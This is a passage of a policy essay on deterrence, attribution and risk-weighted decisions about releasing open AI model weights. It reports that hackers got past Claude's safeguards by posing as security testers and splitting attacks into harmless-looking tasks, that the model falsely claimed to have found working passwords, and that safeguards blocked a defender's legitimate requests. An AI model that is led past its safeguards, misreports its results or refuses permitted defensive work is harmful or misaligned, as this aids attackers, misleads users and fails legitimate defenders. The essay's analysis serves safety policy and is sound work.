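B is the benefit it expects from the attack, p is the chance that the victim identifies it, and C is the cost of the punishment that would follow. (C is a cost here, and not capability as in Singer's formula.)

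Suppose the gain B is 10 and the punishment C is 100. If the state's chance of being caught, p, is 50%, it expects to gain 10 and lose 50, so it holds back. It stops holding back once p falls below 0.1, because the expected punishment is then smaller than the gain. At p = 0.09, for instance, the expected punishment is only 9.

An assessor might rate intent as "low" both for a state that faces a 12% chance of being caught and for one that faces a 90% chance, because neither attacks. But a small improvement in secrecy would tempt only the first state. A useful rating would therefore include how far the chance of being caught could fall before the state decided to attack.

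B and C can change too. In a crisis, B might rise from 10 to 60, and p would then need to be at least 0.6 to prevent an attack. If the two countries are already at war, C may be small because the victim is hitting back anyway. Restraint in peacetime is therefore fairly weak evidence of how a state would behave in a war. Outsiders also have to guess all three numbers, and intelligence services have badly misread governments before.

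### Hiding behind other suspects

The simple rule treats each state separately. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show why this is wrong when victims can't be sure who attacked them. In their model, several possible attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees some evidence and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It can make three kinds of mistake, all of which have happened with computer attacks:

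| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| False alarm | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers hired by Michigan Democrats were running a test. |
| Missed attack | While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's nuclear centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or local sabotage. |
| Wrong culprit | In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. |

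If the defender gains y by punishing the right attacker and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent suspect, it should retaliate only when its confidence in a suspect's guilt is above 1 − y. With y = 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

An attacker in this model compares its benefit with the *extra* risk that an attack brings, because a mistaken defender might punish it even if it does nothing. The rule becomes:

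B > (p₁ − p₀) × C

Let p₁ be the chance that the state is punished if it attacks, and p₀ the chance that it is punished if nobody does. Suppose p₁ is 0.3, p₀ is 0.25, the benefit of attacking (B) is 10, and the punishment (C) is 100. The simple rule predicts restraint, because the expected punishment after an attack is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which exceeds the benefit. But the state attacks, because attacking adds only 5 to the punishment it already expects. Reducing false alarms lowers p₀ and so increases the punishment that attacking adds, which is why it always strengthens deterrence in the model.

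The main result is that one country's aggression encourages the others. If two countries attack equally often and the evidence can't separate them, the defender gives each a 50% chance of guilt. If one becomes four times as active, those chances change to 80% for that country and 20% for the quieter one. The quieter country can now attack at less risk, so it attacks more often.

According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics opening ceremony through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers have most reason to imitate countries that are aggressive or easy to identify, since those countries draw the most suspicion. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*,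 the United States didn't retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of thefts from military networks in the early 2000s, because it wasn't sure who was responsible. Investigators had traced the thefts to Chinese addresses, but other countries could have used those too.

### When better detection makes things worse

It seems obvious that a victim should want better evidence. Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements backfire, using an invented case in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure:

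1. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly reads the rest as Israeli. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli ones and reads a third correctly. Given the chance, Israel attacks 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with a probability of 76%, so Iran retaliates.
2. Iran improves its detection and no longer misses any Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi with a probability of only 38%, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
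3. Saudi Arabia is now safe and attacks whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli are therefore Saudi, and Iran's confidence in those cases drops to 62%. It stops retaliating against Israel too.
4. Both countries attack at every opportunity.

Better detection helps if the defender can also identify who carried out the newly detected attacks. Even then, looking for near-certain proof can do harm. In another example, American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. When an attack contains the snippet, they are certain North Korea is responsible. But when an apparent attack from North Korean servers lacks it, they start to wonder whether it was an attack at all. They retaliate less in those cases, and North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

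These results are mathematical, with some historical illustrations, and nobody has tested them on a large set of attacks. They assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's detection is. They fit hacking best, because so many states and criminals do it that there are always other plausible suspects. There would be far fewer for a state planning to kill a million people.

### Weapons and access in reserve

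The US government believes that several states have biological weapons programmes or are doing research that could support one. The U.S. Department of State's annual review of treaty compliance, *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), found that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Radio Free Asia article adds that the country has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s. The 2021 edition of the review made a similar accusation against Russia.

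The wording on China is weaker. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report says that the Chinese military continued research in 2024 on biology and toxins with potential military uses, and that AI was part of the effort. The newspaper says the report also raises concerns about research in Iran.

These are a rival government's accusations, and American analysts were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Research with potential military uses is also far from being a weapon. Still, even if only the North Korean finding is right, a very poor and hostile state has had such weapons within reach for sixty years without carrying out a known large attack. No state is known to have carried out such an attack since Japan did in China during the Second World War.

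The clearest example in computing is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought the targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war with the United States.

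If the agencies are right, a single rating for China's intent to sabotage American infrastructure would be misleading, because its behaviour so far would merit a low rating and its preparations a high one. A matrix could instead give one rating for peacetime and another for a war over Taiwan.

### Restraint without punishment

Some reasons to hold back would remain even if an attacker could be sure of never getting caught. The simple rule can include them as a further cost, D:

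B > p × C + D

If B is 10 and D is 15, the state won't attack even when p is zero. Losing attribution therefore matters a lot when D is small but hardly at all when D is large.

For contagious diseases, D may be very large, because an epidemic could come back and kill the attacker's own people. Even a disease that doesn't spread between people can escape from a weapons laboratory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people living nearby. Disabling a foreign power station is much safer for the attacker, so restraint in that case depends more on fear of punishment.

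Many of these weapons are also not very useful. A germ takes days to make soldiers ill, and wind can carry gas the wrong way. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers saw little military need for them. Norms also restrain states to some degree, since most governments have signed treaties against these weapons and their leaders and officers may sincerely find them repugnant. It is hard to judge how much norms matter, because a leader with no use for a weapon can easily condemn it.

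The history of chemical weapons suggests that norms and limited usefulness aren't enough by themselves to make states hold back. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, notes a general view that these weapons have little military value and put civilians at too much risk. Yet they have killed thousands of people since 1993, when countries began signing the treaty that bans them. In 2013, Syria's government used sarin against its own people, who had no way to retaliate.

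States have also used tiny amounts of nerve agent for murder. North Korean agents killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother this way in 2017, according to the US government, and Britain blamed Russia for a poisoning in Salisbury the next year that later led to a bystander's death. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over Salisbury, a mild punishment compared with what a mass attack would bring. So the same state may have high intent to assassinate someone and very low intent to start an epidemic, even if both involve banned weapons.

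### Would a state use terrorists?

A state that fears punishment might try to avoid it by giving the weapon to somebody else. The fear that Iraq might do this was one of the justifications for invading it after September 11. Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, argue that this strategy makes little sense for nuclear weapons, because a leader who didn't care about retaliation could attack directly, and one who did would need to be confident of staying anonymous.

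Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they looked at ordinary terrorist attacks. The more people an attack killed, the more likely investigators were to find out who did it:

| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| High-casualty attacks (about 100 or more deaths) anywhere | 73% |
| Attacks that killed 10 or more in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The 73% figure is from the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a brief by the same two researchers. They attribute the pattern to governments putting far more effort into solving the worst attacks. They also think people pay too much attention to matching the material in a bomb to the reactor it came from. Investigators have mostly solved cases with phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies.

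The figures cover only the group that carried out the attack, so identifying the group's sponsor takes another step. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, because a state would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and most such groups have only one or two sponsors. By their count, Pakistan was the only state sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

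With 37 attacks, the true attribution rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Suppose investigators also had only a 50% chance of tracing the group to its sponsor. Then p would be 0.43, still more than four times the level at which restraint fails in the earlier example. The punishment for nuclear terrorism would also be enormous, so I think the argument holds even with quite pessimistic numbers.

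A reader of their article asked whether a government could blame a rogue faction in its own security services. Press replied that an adviser who proposed this to Iran's leader would probably hang, since the plan would depend on an enraged enemy showing mercy. He accepted that a bomb could fall into the wrong hands if a regime collapsed, but that is a different danger from a deliberate handover.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Making a pathogen doesn't require nuclear material, so there are more possible sources, and an AI model that helped more people make one would add to them. An attack might also look like a natural outbreak at first. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI didn't name a culprit until 2008, when it identified an army scientist who had died before he could be tried. A later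 scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone was inconclusive. The case shows that even a huge investigation can take years, although five deaths would have been too few for Lieber and Press's American sample, and a much deadlier attack would have received even more attention.

### What investigators look for

After a computer attack, investigators look at which systems the attackers chose, which servers they used, the language and style of their code, and who had a motive. Skill used to be another clue. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that a sophisticated operation pointed to a state and a crude one to amateurs or petty criminals.

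Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. In one case, undergraduates at a Chinese university used Claude to search for unknown software flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

Suppose states carry out nine of every ten highly skilled attacks on government ministries. A victim that sees such an attack can be 90% sure that a state did it. If criminals and students with AI then add nine such attacks for every original ten, the states' share falls to 9 in 19, or 47%. A victim that retaliates only when it is 75% sure would now need other evidence, even though the states are behaving as before. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, the states can hide behind the new attackers.

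### The November 2025 report

A developer that runs its own service has evidence nobody else has. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent ten days tracing it. That November, its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main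 steps, such as moving from looking for a weakness to exploiting it. Claude sometimes hindered them by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic could reconstruct all this because the requests went through its own systems. It closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and shared what it knew with the authorities. But the records didn't prevent the attack, because the hackers got into several networks before Anthropic stopped them. The report also gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

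The hackers could have avoided using an American company's model, since China has capable models of its own, including open ones. Perhaps they thought Claude was better, or didn't expect Anthropic to notice. They may also not have cared much about being caught, because states rarely punish spying severely. If the benefit B is 10 and the penalty C is only 5, even certain discovery won't deter a spy.

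Company records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's owner was not the attacker during that period.

### When no company has the records

Once a model's weights are public, the developer has no records of its use and, according to Tse and colleagues, can't trace misuse back to its source. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the more sophisticated attackers may choose open models for this reason.

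How much this matters depends on the rest of the evidence. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that a developer's records would identify the attacker 40% of the time, independently of other clues.

| Attack | Chance of identification without records | Chance with records |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing | 90% | 94% |
| Quiet sabotage of a company's computers | 5% | 43% |

Losing the records makes almost no difference to deterrence in the mass killing case. In the sabotage case, it lowers p from well above the 10% threshold to below it, so a state that would have held back now attacks.

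Other evidence can be good even in computer cases. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine. The company linked it to Russian espionage using the operator's language, methods and targets, and public reports about a known group. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described one of the methods, which involved hijacking hotel Wi-Fi. Much of this evidence would still have existed if the hackers had run a downloaded model, although it might have taken longer to put together.

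### What a strong state gains from a release

The case for worrying less about strong states is that they can build their own models. AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and a government that can call on a leading laboratory may already have something better. Such a government also doesn't need an open release to keep its work secret, since no foreign company can see what it does with a model on its own computers. Its tools wouldn't identify it either. The hackers in the November report relied overwhelmingly on free security software that anyone can download.

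A public model could give a strong state other suspects to hide among, which the state can't create by itself. Suppose only four states have a model that can run a certain kind of attack. If they are equally likely culprits, each gets 25% of the suspicion. If a release gives the same ability to 40 other groups, and all 44 are equally likely, each state's share falls to about 2%.

Suspects won't all be equally likely, though, because investigators consider motive. A criminal gang has little reason to shut down a port without asking for money, and few students would do it on the day an invasion begins. A state is best hidden when its attack looks like something many others would want to do. In June 2017, a program called NotPetya demanded ransoms from victims in Ukraine and then spread around the world, causing an estimated $10 billion in damage. It looked like extortion, but paying didn't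 recover the files. American and British officials publicly blamed the Russian military about eight months later. The disguise failed, but it would probably work better if AI had made real extortion of that kind more common. Some gangs also work for governments, which makes it harder to tell criminal attacks from state ones.

Weaker states may gain more than strong ones from the release of a leading AI model. North Korea has far less computing power than China or the United States and would struggle to train such a model itself. A published model could make its hackers more capable and also increase the number of groups that might have carried out their attacks. A resource ranking puts North Korea below the strongest states, but a release could change its behaviour more than theirs.

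Any of these states can already download a capable model and use it without leaving records with its developer, so another release of similar quality would do little to help them deny an attack. A model much better than existing open ones would help more, because it would let people without a state's resources carry out attacks that only states can manage today.

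## Can a rating of intent hold for model weights that cannot be recalled?

A developer rates intent when it decides whether to release a model, but published weights stay usable for years. An assessor may be right that a government would hold back in 2026 without knowing who will run it in 2031. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open models come with "no undo button". Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

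Military planners distrust intent partly because it can change faster than forces can, but they can at least move troops when they revise their estimate of it.

### How intent changes

A restrained actor can become dangerous in several ways:

- **New leaders.** An election, coup or revolution can put people with different aims in charge of the same laboratories.
- **War.** A government that is losing a war has more to gain from a drastic step and less to fear from retaliation.
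- **Radicalisation.** In February 1990 Aum Shinrikyo ran 25 candidates for Japan's parliament, and all of them lost. The sect had already committed murders, but within months its members were spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks.
- **The end of deterrence.** A state that wanted to attack all along may decide that nobody could trace the attack, or that the victim can no longer hit back.

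Iran shows how quickly a change of leaders can invalidate a rating of intent. In the 1970s the United States delivered 79 F-14s, among its most advanced fighters, to the Shah. At the end of 1977 President Carter toasted Iran as "an island of stability", and in August 1978 the CIA judged that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. The Shah fled in January 1979, and that November militants seized the American embassy. Less than two years after Carter's toast, the confident rating of low intent no longer held, but Iran still had the planes.

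The planes needed American spare parts, though, and many stopped flying after Washington cut off the supply. A downloaded model needs no parts from its developer. Iran also used its F-14s mainly against Iraq, so a government that turns hostile won't necessarily use everything it has against the country that supplied it.

### Twenty restrained actors

Suppose a new model would enable 20 governments and organised groups to cause a catastrophe, and all of them are holding back when the developer publishes it. Each has a 1% chance per year of turning hostile. For all 20 to stay restrained for five years, a 99% chance has to come good 100 times in a row. The chance that at least one actor turns hostile is therefore:

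1 − 0.99^(20 × 5) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

This is the formula behind Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual, except that it counts years as well as people. If an assessor rated all 20 of these actors as safe for five years, each rating would have a 95% chance of being right, but at least one would probably be wrong.

The figures of 20 and 1% are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the number of actors and their yearly chance of turning hostile stay constant, and that each actor turns hostile independently of the others. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a war or an economic collapse could turn several governments hostile at once. The table shows the result of changing one assumption at a time.

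| Change to the assumptions | Chance that at least one turns hostile |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| The period is six months | 10% |
| Each actor's yearly chance is 0.1% | 10% |
| Each actor's yearly chance is 3% | 95% |
| Ten more actors become able to use the model each year | 87% |
| Half of each actor's risk comes from an event that would turn all 20 | 41% |
| All 20 always turn together | 5% |

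The average number of actors that turn hostile is about one in both the first row and the last, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. If the actors are independent, most likely none, one or two of them turn hostile. If they always move together, there is a 95% chance that none do and a 5% chance that all 20 do at once. If one attack encourages others to copy it, the number of attackers increases, but the 63% is unchanged because someone still has to attack first.

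The 63% is also the chance that at least one actor becomes hostile, and the chance of a catastrophe is much lower. If one in ten newly hostile actors attacked successfully, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 10%.

The 20 actors in the calculation should also all be ones that need the model. This excludes states whose own laboratories could already do the job, but includes weaker states and some well-organised groups.

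### How long one release adds risk

The example's five-year period may be far too long. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. Anyone who turned hostile after that could have used one of those models instead. If a release adds risk for only six weeks, the 63% falls to about 2%.

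The period for which a rating of intent holds may be zero. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why the company published its Inkling models. The company retrained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, then tested those versions on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The retrained versions gave no help beyond what people could already get from open models available to download.

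Defences also improve, and an old model is much less useful to an attacker once the weaknesses it can find have been fixed. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before open models can find them.

These are good arguments, and they make the 63% a poor estimate for a typical release that is no better than existing open models. They are weaker for a model that is much better than the existing ones.

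The argument about defences fits hacking much better than biology, because software companies can send out a fix in days and nobody can do that for the human body. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models may be able to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly with widely available materials. He says defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models, but Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

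Further training can also make an old model more capable. According to Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting software flaws. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another organisation could have attempted similar training. Few attackers have the computing power or skill for this today, but a developer's release-day tests don't measure the most that anyone will ever get out of a model.

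A dangerous model's release stops adding risk once an equally dangerous model is published, but people remain exposed for as long as either model is useful to attackers. If one company publishes such a model in January and another publishes its equal in July, the first company can say that it added only six months of exposure. But if the second company released its model only because the first had, the first is responsible for more than six months.

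Finally, another equally capable model may not follow. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools that find software flaws. If rules like these came to cover open weights, the last strong model published before them could remain the best one available to attackers for years.

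### Evidence that would settle the period

A released model stops adding risk once somebody publishes an equally capable open model or defences make the released model's help useless to attackers. A developer can look for evidence of both.

A developer would need release dates and test results for each dangerous capability separately. AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other capabilities. A developer worried about pathogens needs the same comparison for biology.

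The useful measure for defences is the number of systems that still have a given weakness six months, a year and two years after a model can first exploit it. In biology, the useful measures would be how long a new vaccine takes to reach people and what share of DNA suppliers screen their orders. Investigators could also record which models attackers use. If two-year-old models are still used in successful attacks, they are still useful to attackers, whatever their benchmark scores. Testers could also retest old weights each year with newer tools and more training, to see whether the models have become more dangerous.

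Suppose this evidence suggested that an equally capable hacking model would appear in six months and that defences would take three years to catch up. The relevant period would then be six months, and in the example with 20 actors, the chance that at least one turns hostile in that time would be 10%. If an equally capable biology model would take three years to appear and good defences would take five, the period would be three years and the chance would be 45%. The same rating of intent would therefore be tolerable for releasing the hacking model but nearly worthless for releasing the biology model.

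The developer would still have to forecast the period before the release. Past gaps are only a rough guide, and it is hard to predict anything about AI three years ahead.

### What a provider can do about intent

Under closed access, the provider can watch for signs of hostile intent and close an account when they appear, so nobody has to predict what an actor will want in 2031. In the example, if the provider stopped four out of five newly hostile actors before they did any damage, each actor's yearly chance of becoming a threat through the model would fall from 1% to 0.2%. The chance that at least one actor becomes such a threat within five years would fall from 63% to 18%.

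A provider can also vet people before giving them access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders, along with a model made for cybersecurity. If an approved user later turns out to be an attacker, the company can revoke their access.

The four-out-of-five figure is generous. Criminals use stolen accounts, and in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 the hackers got into several networks before Anthropic stopped them. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override its safety training. Rivals can also train their own models on a closed model's answers. This is called distillation, and Amodei wants to stop it where it happens on an industrial scale. If somebody steals the weights, the developer has no more control over that copy than over one it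 published.

Providers also mistake defenders for attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests. A defender studying an attack asks many of the same questions as somebody planning one, so a provider that refuses every suspicious question will turn away people it wants to help.

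Keeping one model closed matters less once a comparable open model exists. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says the company began limiting its hacking capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in 2026, and that other companies have since released open models only a few months behind. An actor that later turns hostile can download one of them.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

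A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can put off the irreversible step. Thinking Machines suggests first offering the model to a limited group of users on the company's own service, then opening that service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Customers could also retrain the model on the company's servers without receiving the files. Nobody can reverse a release that turns out badly, and a model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safer to publish once defences improve.

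On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings in the meantime. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the model's page, Z.AI calls this ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so the ability can't have been a complete surprise.

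Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The two-week delay was very short compared with the years over which intent can change. In the example, the chance that one of the 20 actors turns hostile during the delay is below 1%. The delay was more useful for finding out what the model could do and for giving defenders a head start. On the day of the announcement, Z.AI also opened a public list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. Many of those projects depend on volunteers, who would have struggled to fix everything in two weeks.

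Z.AI also announced the length of the delay at the start. Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically end in a release, and this matters more than their length. A developer with a publication date in mind may find it hard to act on bad news, although Z.AI could presumably have extended the delay if its partners had found something alarming. Thinking Machines hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping.

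A longer trial wouldn't tell a developer much about future intent either. Six months of hosted use can show how criminals try to abuse a model today, but the developer can't use it to predict which government will fall in three years.

Another intermediate step is to send the weights only to approved users, but this is also hard to reverse. Meta tried it with its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody leaked the files online about a week later.

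### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability from the model before publishing it. If this works, the developer doesn't need to forecast anyone's intent, because no one who downloads the weights gets the ability, even if they turn hostile years later.

Moonshot tried this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its hacking ability rose steadily during this extra training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

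The company then measured the difference with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
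|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, and a model that solves 81% of these tasks is still very capable at hacking.

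The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to Moonshot. Moonshot's full version would have been the best open model of the four on this test by about five points. The trimmed version scores about five points below DeepSeek's model, which attackers could already get, so by this measure its release added little to what they could do.

Moonshot says it wants to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule sensibly limits the risk that one release adds, but it sets no upper limit on what Moonshot may publish. If closed models become twice as dangerous, the rule allows open models to become twice as dangerous three months later, and the released weights will still be available when somebody's intent changes.

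It is also unclear how permanent the cuts are. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models that never saw dangerous material resisted later retraining much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. But users can supply the missing information when they run the model. Kimi K3's weights were also public, so a well-funded group could start from those and do the extra training with the security material left in.

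Removing dangerous data may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines reasons that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as protocols and the conditions under which they work, and that a model has to read these somewhere. Hacking is closer to ordinary programming, so it is harder to remove without harming useful skills. Early studies support removing data for biology, though a model that reasons well enough might work out what its developer left out. Developers could test this by comparing models with and without the dangerous biological data and publishing the results, as Moonshot did for hacking.

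## How would a release decision change if intent were counted?

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of Model X, which gives attackers moderate help with hacking and slight help with biological weapons. The developer expects another company to publish an equally capable model in a year, so it has to judge the risk that publishing would add during that year. Every number in this example is an assumption.

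### A review by tier alone

The developer tests how much Model X helps attackers with different resources, compared with the best open model they can already download. It will withhold the weights if any attacker's chance of success rises by at least 5 percentage points for hacking or 1 point for biology.

| Attacker and harm | Chance of success now | With Model X | Gain in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
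| Strong state sabotages a power grid | 70% | 71% | 1 | Pass |
| Professional gang extorts a company | 20% | 30% | 10 | Fail |
| Amateur extorts a company | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | Pass |
| Trained biologists with a laboratory start an epidemic | 30% | 32% | 2 | Fail |
| Small untrained group starts an epidemic | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 | Pass |

Two rows fail, so the developer withholds the weights.

Even this review relies a little on intent, because the developer tested only five of the 15 possible pairs of attacker and harm, and the ten it left out include gangs starting epidemics.

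### The same review with intent

The developer now also estimates how often each kind of attacker would try:

Added harm per year = attempts per year × gain in chance of success × harm per successful attack

The number of attempts depends on how many such attackers exist and what they want. A row fails if the added harm reaches $500 million or 10 deaths a year. These cut-offs stand in for the model's benefits, which a real review would have to estimate.

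| Attackers and harm | Attempts a year | Gain in points | Harm per success | Added harm a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong states, sabotage | 0.02 | 1 | $10 billion | $2 million | Pass |
| Gangs, extortion | 10,000 | 10 | $1 million | $1 billion | Fail |
| Amateurs, extortion | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $100 million | Pass |
| Trained biologists, epidemic | 0.01 | 2 | 10,000 deaths | 2 deaths | Pass |
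| Small groups, epidemic | 2 | 0.2 | 10,000 deaths | 40 deaths | Fail |

The two reviews agree about hacking because gangs want money and Model X helps them get it. But the reviews disagree about both biology rows. The trained biologists gain ten times as much from the model as the small groups do, but they almost never attack. The small groups gain very little, yet they account for 40 of the 42 added deaths because a few of them are trying to attack.

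The developer withholds Model X after either review, but would then fix different things. Suppose it retrains the model with less security data, which cuts the gangs' gain to 3 points, and without advanced biology papers, which cuts the biologists' gain to 0.5. Every row now passes the tier-only review, so a developer using that review publishes the model. If the developer counts intent, it still withholds the model because the small groups' gain hasn't changed. To publish, it would have to find out which practical advice helps beginners and remove it.

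The biology results are sensitive to the guesses about intent. The small groups' row would pass if they made fewer than 0.5 attempts a year instead of 2. The biologists' row would fail at 0.05 attempts a year instead of 0.01. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, at least one trained scientist has carried out a biological attack in the past 25 years. One attempt in 25 years is 0.04 a year, which would mean 8 added deaths, close to the cut-off. But the letters killed five people, so they may be a poor guide to how often scientists attempt mass murder.

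### A pure worst-case rule

Under a pure worst-case rule, the developer assumes that everyone who could use the model to cause one of these harms will try. Gangs and amateurs are already trying as often as they can, so their rows stay the same. Suppose there are 10 strong states, 2,000 trained teams and 100,000 small groups, and each tries once a year. The states would add $1 billion in damage, the trained teams 400,000 deaths and the small groups 2 million deaths. Only the amateurs' row would pass.

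With this rule, nobody has to argue about motives. But hardly any useful model would pass it, because even a gain of 0.001 points for the small groups would add 10,000 deaths.

The worst-case rule also requires the developer to know the worst a model can do. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". So a developer following the rule still has to judge how much its tests might have missed.

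### Using intent to choose the tests

A developer can make modest use of intent by letting it decide which attackers to imitate in tests. If it could afford only one biology trial of Model X, it would recruit beginners, because small groups are the ones trying to start epidemics. This requires only a rough ranking of attackers by intent. The drawback is that the developer doesn't learn how much the model helps the attackers it skips, and one of them could turn hostile after the release.

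Worst-case thinking is better for deciding how far testers should go in modifying the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate attackers who retrain an open model or edit its weights, and to judge the model by the most that a well-resourced team could get out of it. Hostile teams with those skills may be rare, but a single team could release the altered model to everyone. Testers could combine the two approaches by first stripping the safeguards as an expert would, then giving the stripped model to beginners. OpenAI did the first step with gpt-oss.

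### Using intent to weight expected harm

The second table above weights expected harm by intent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly counts intentions as part of threat when it applies the formula behind the US government's SHIRA assessments to AI.

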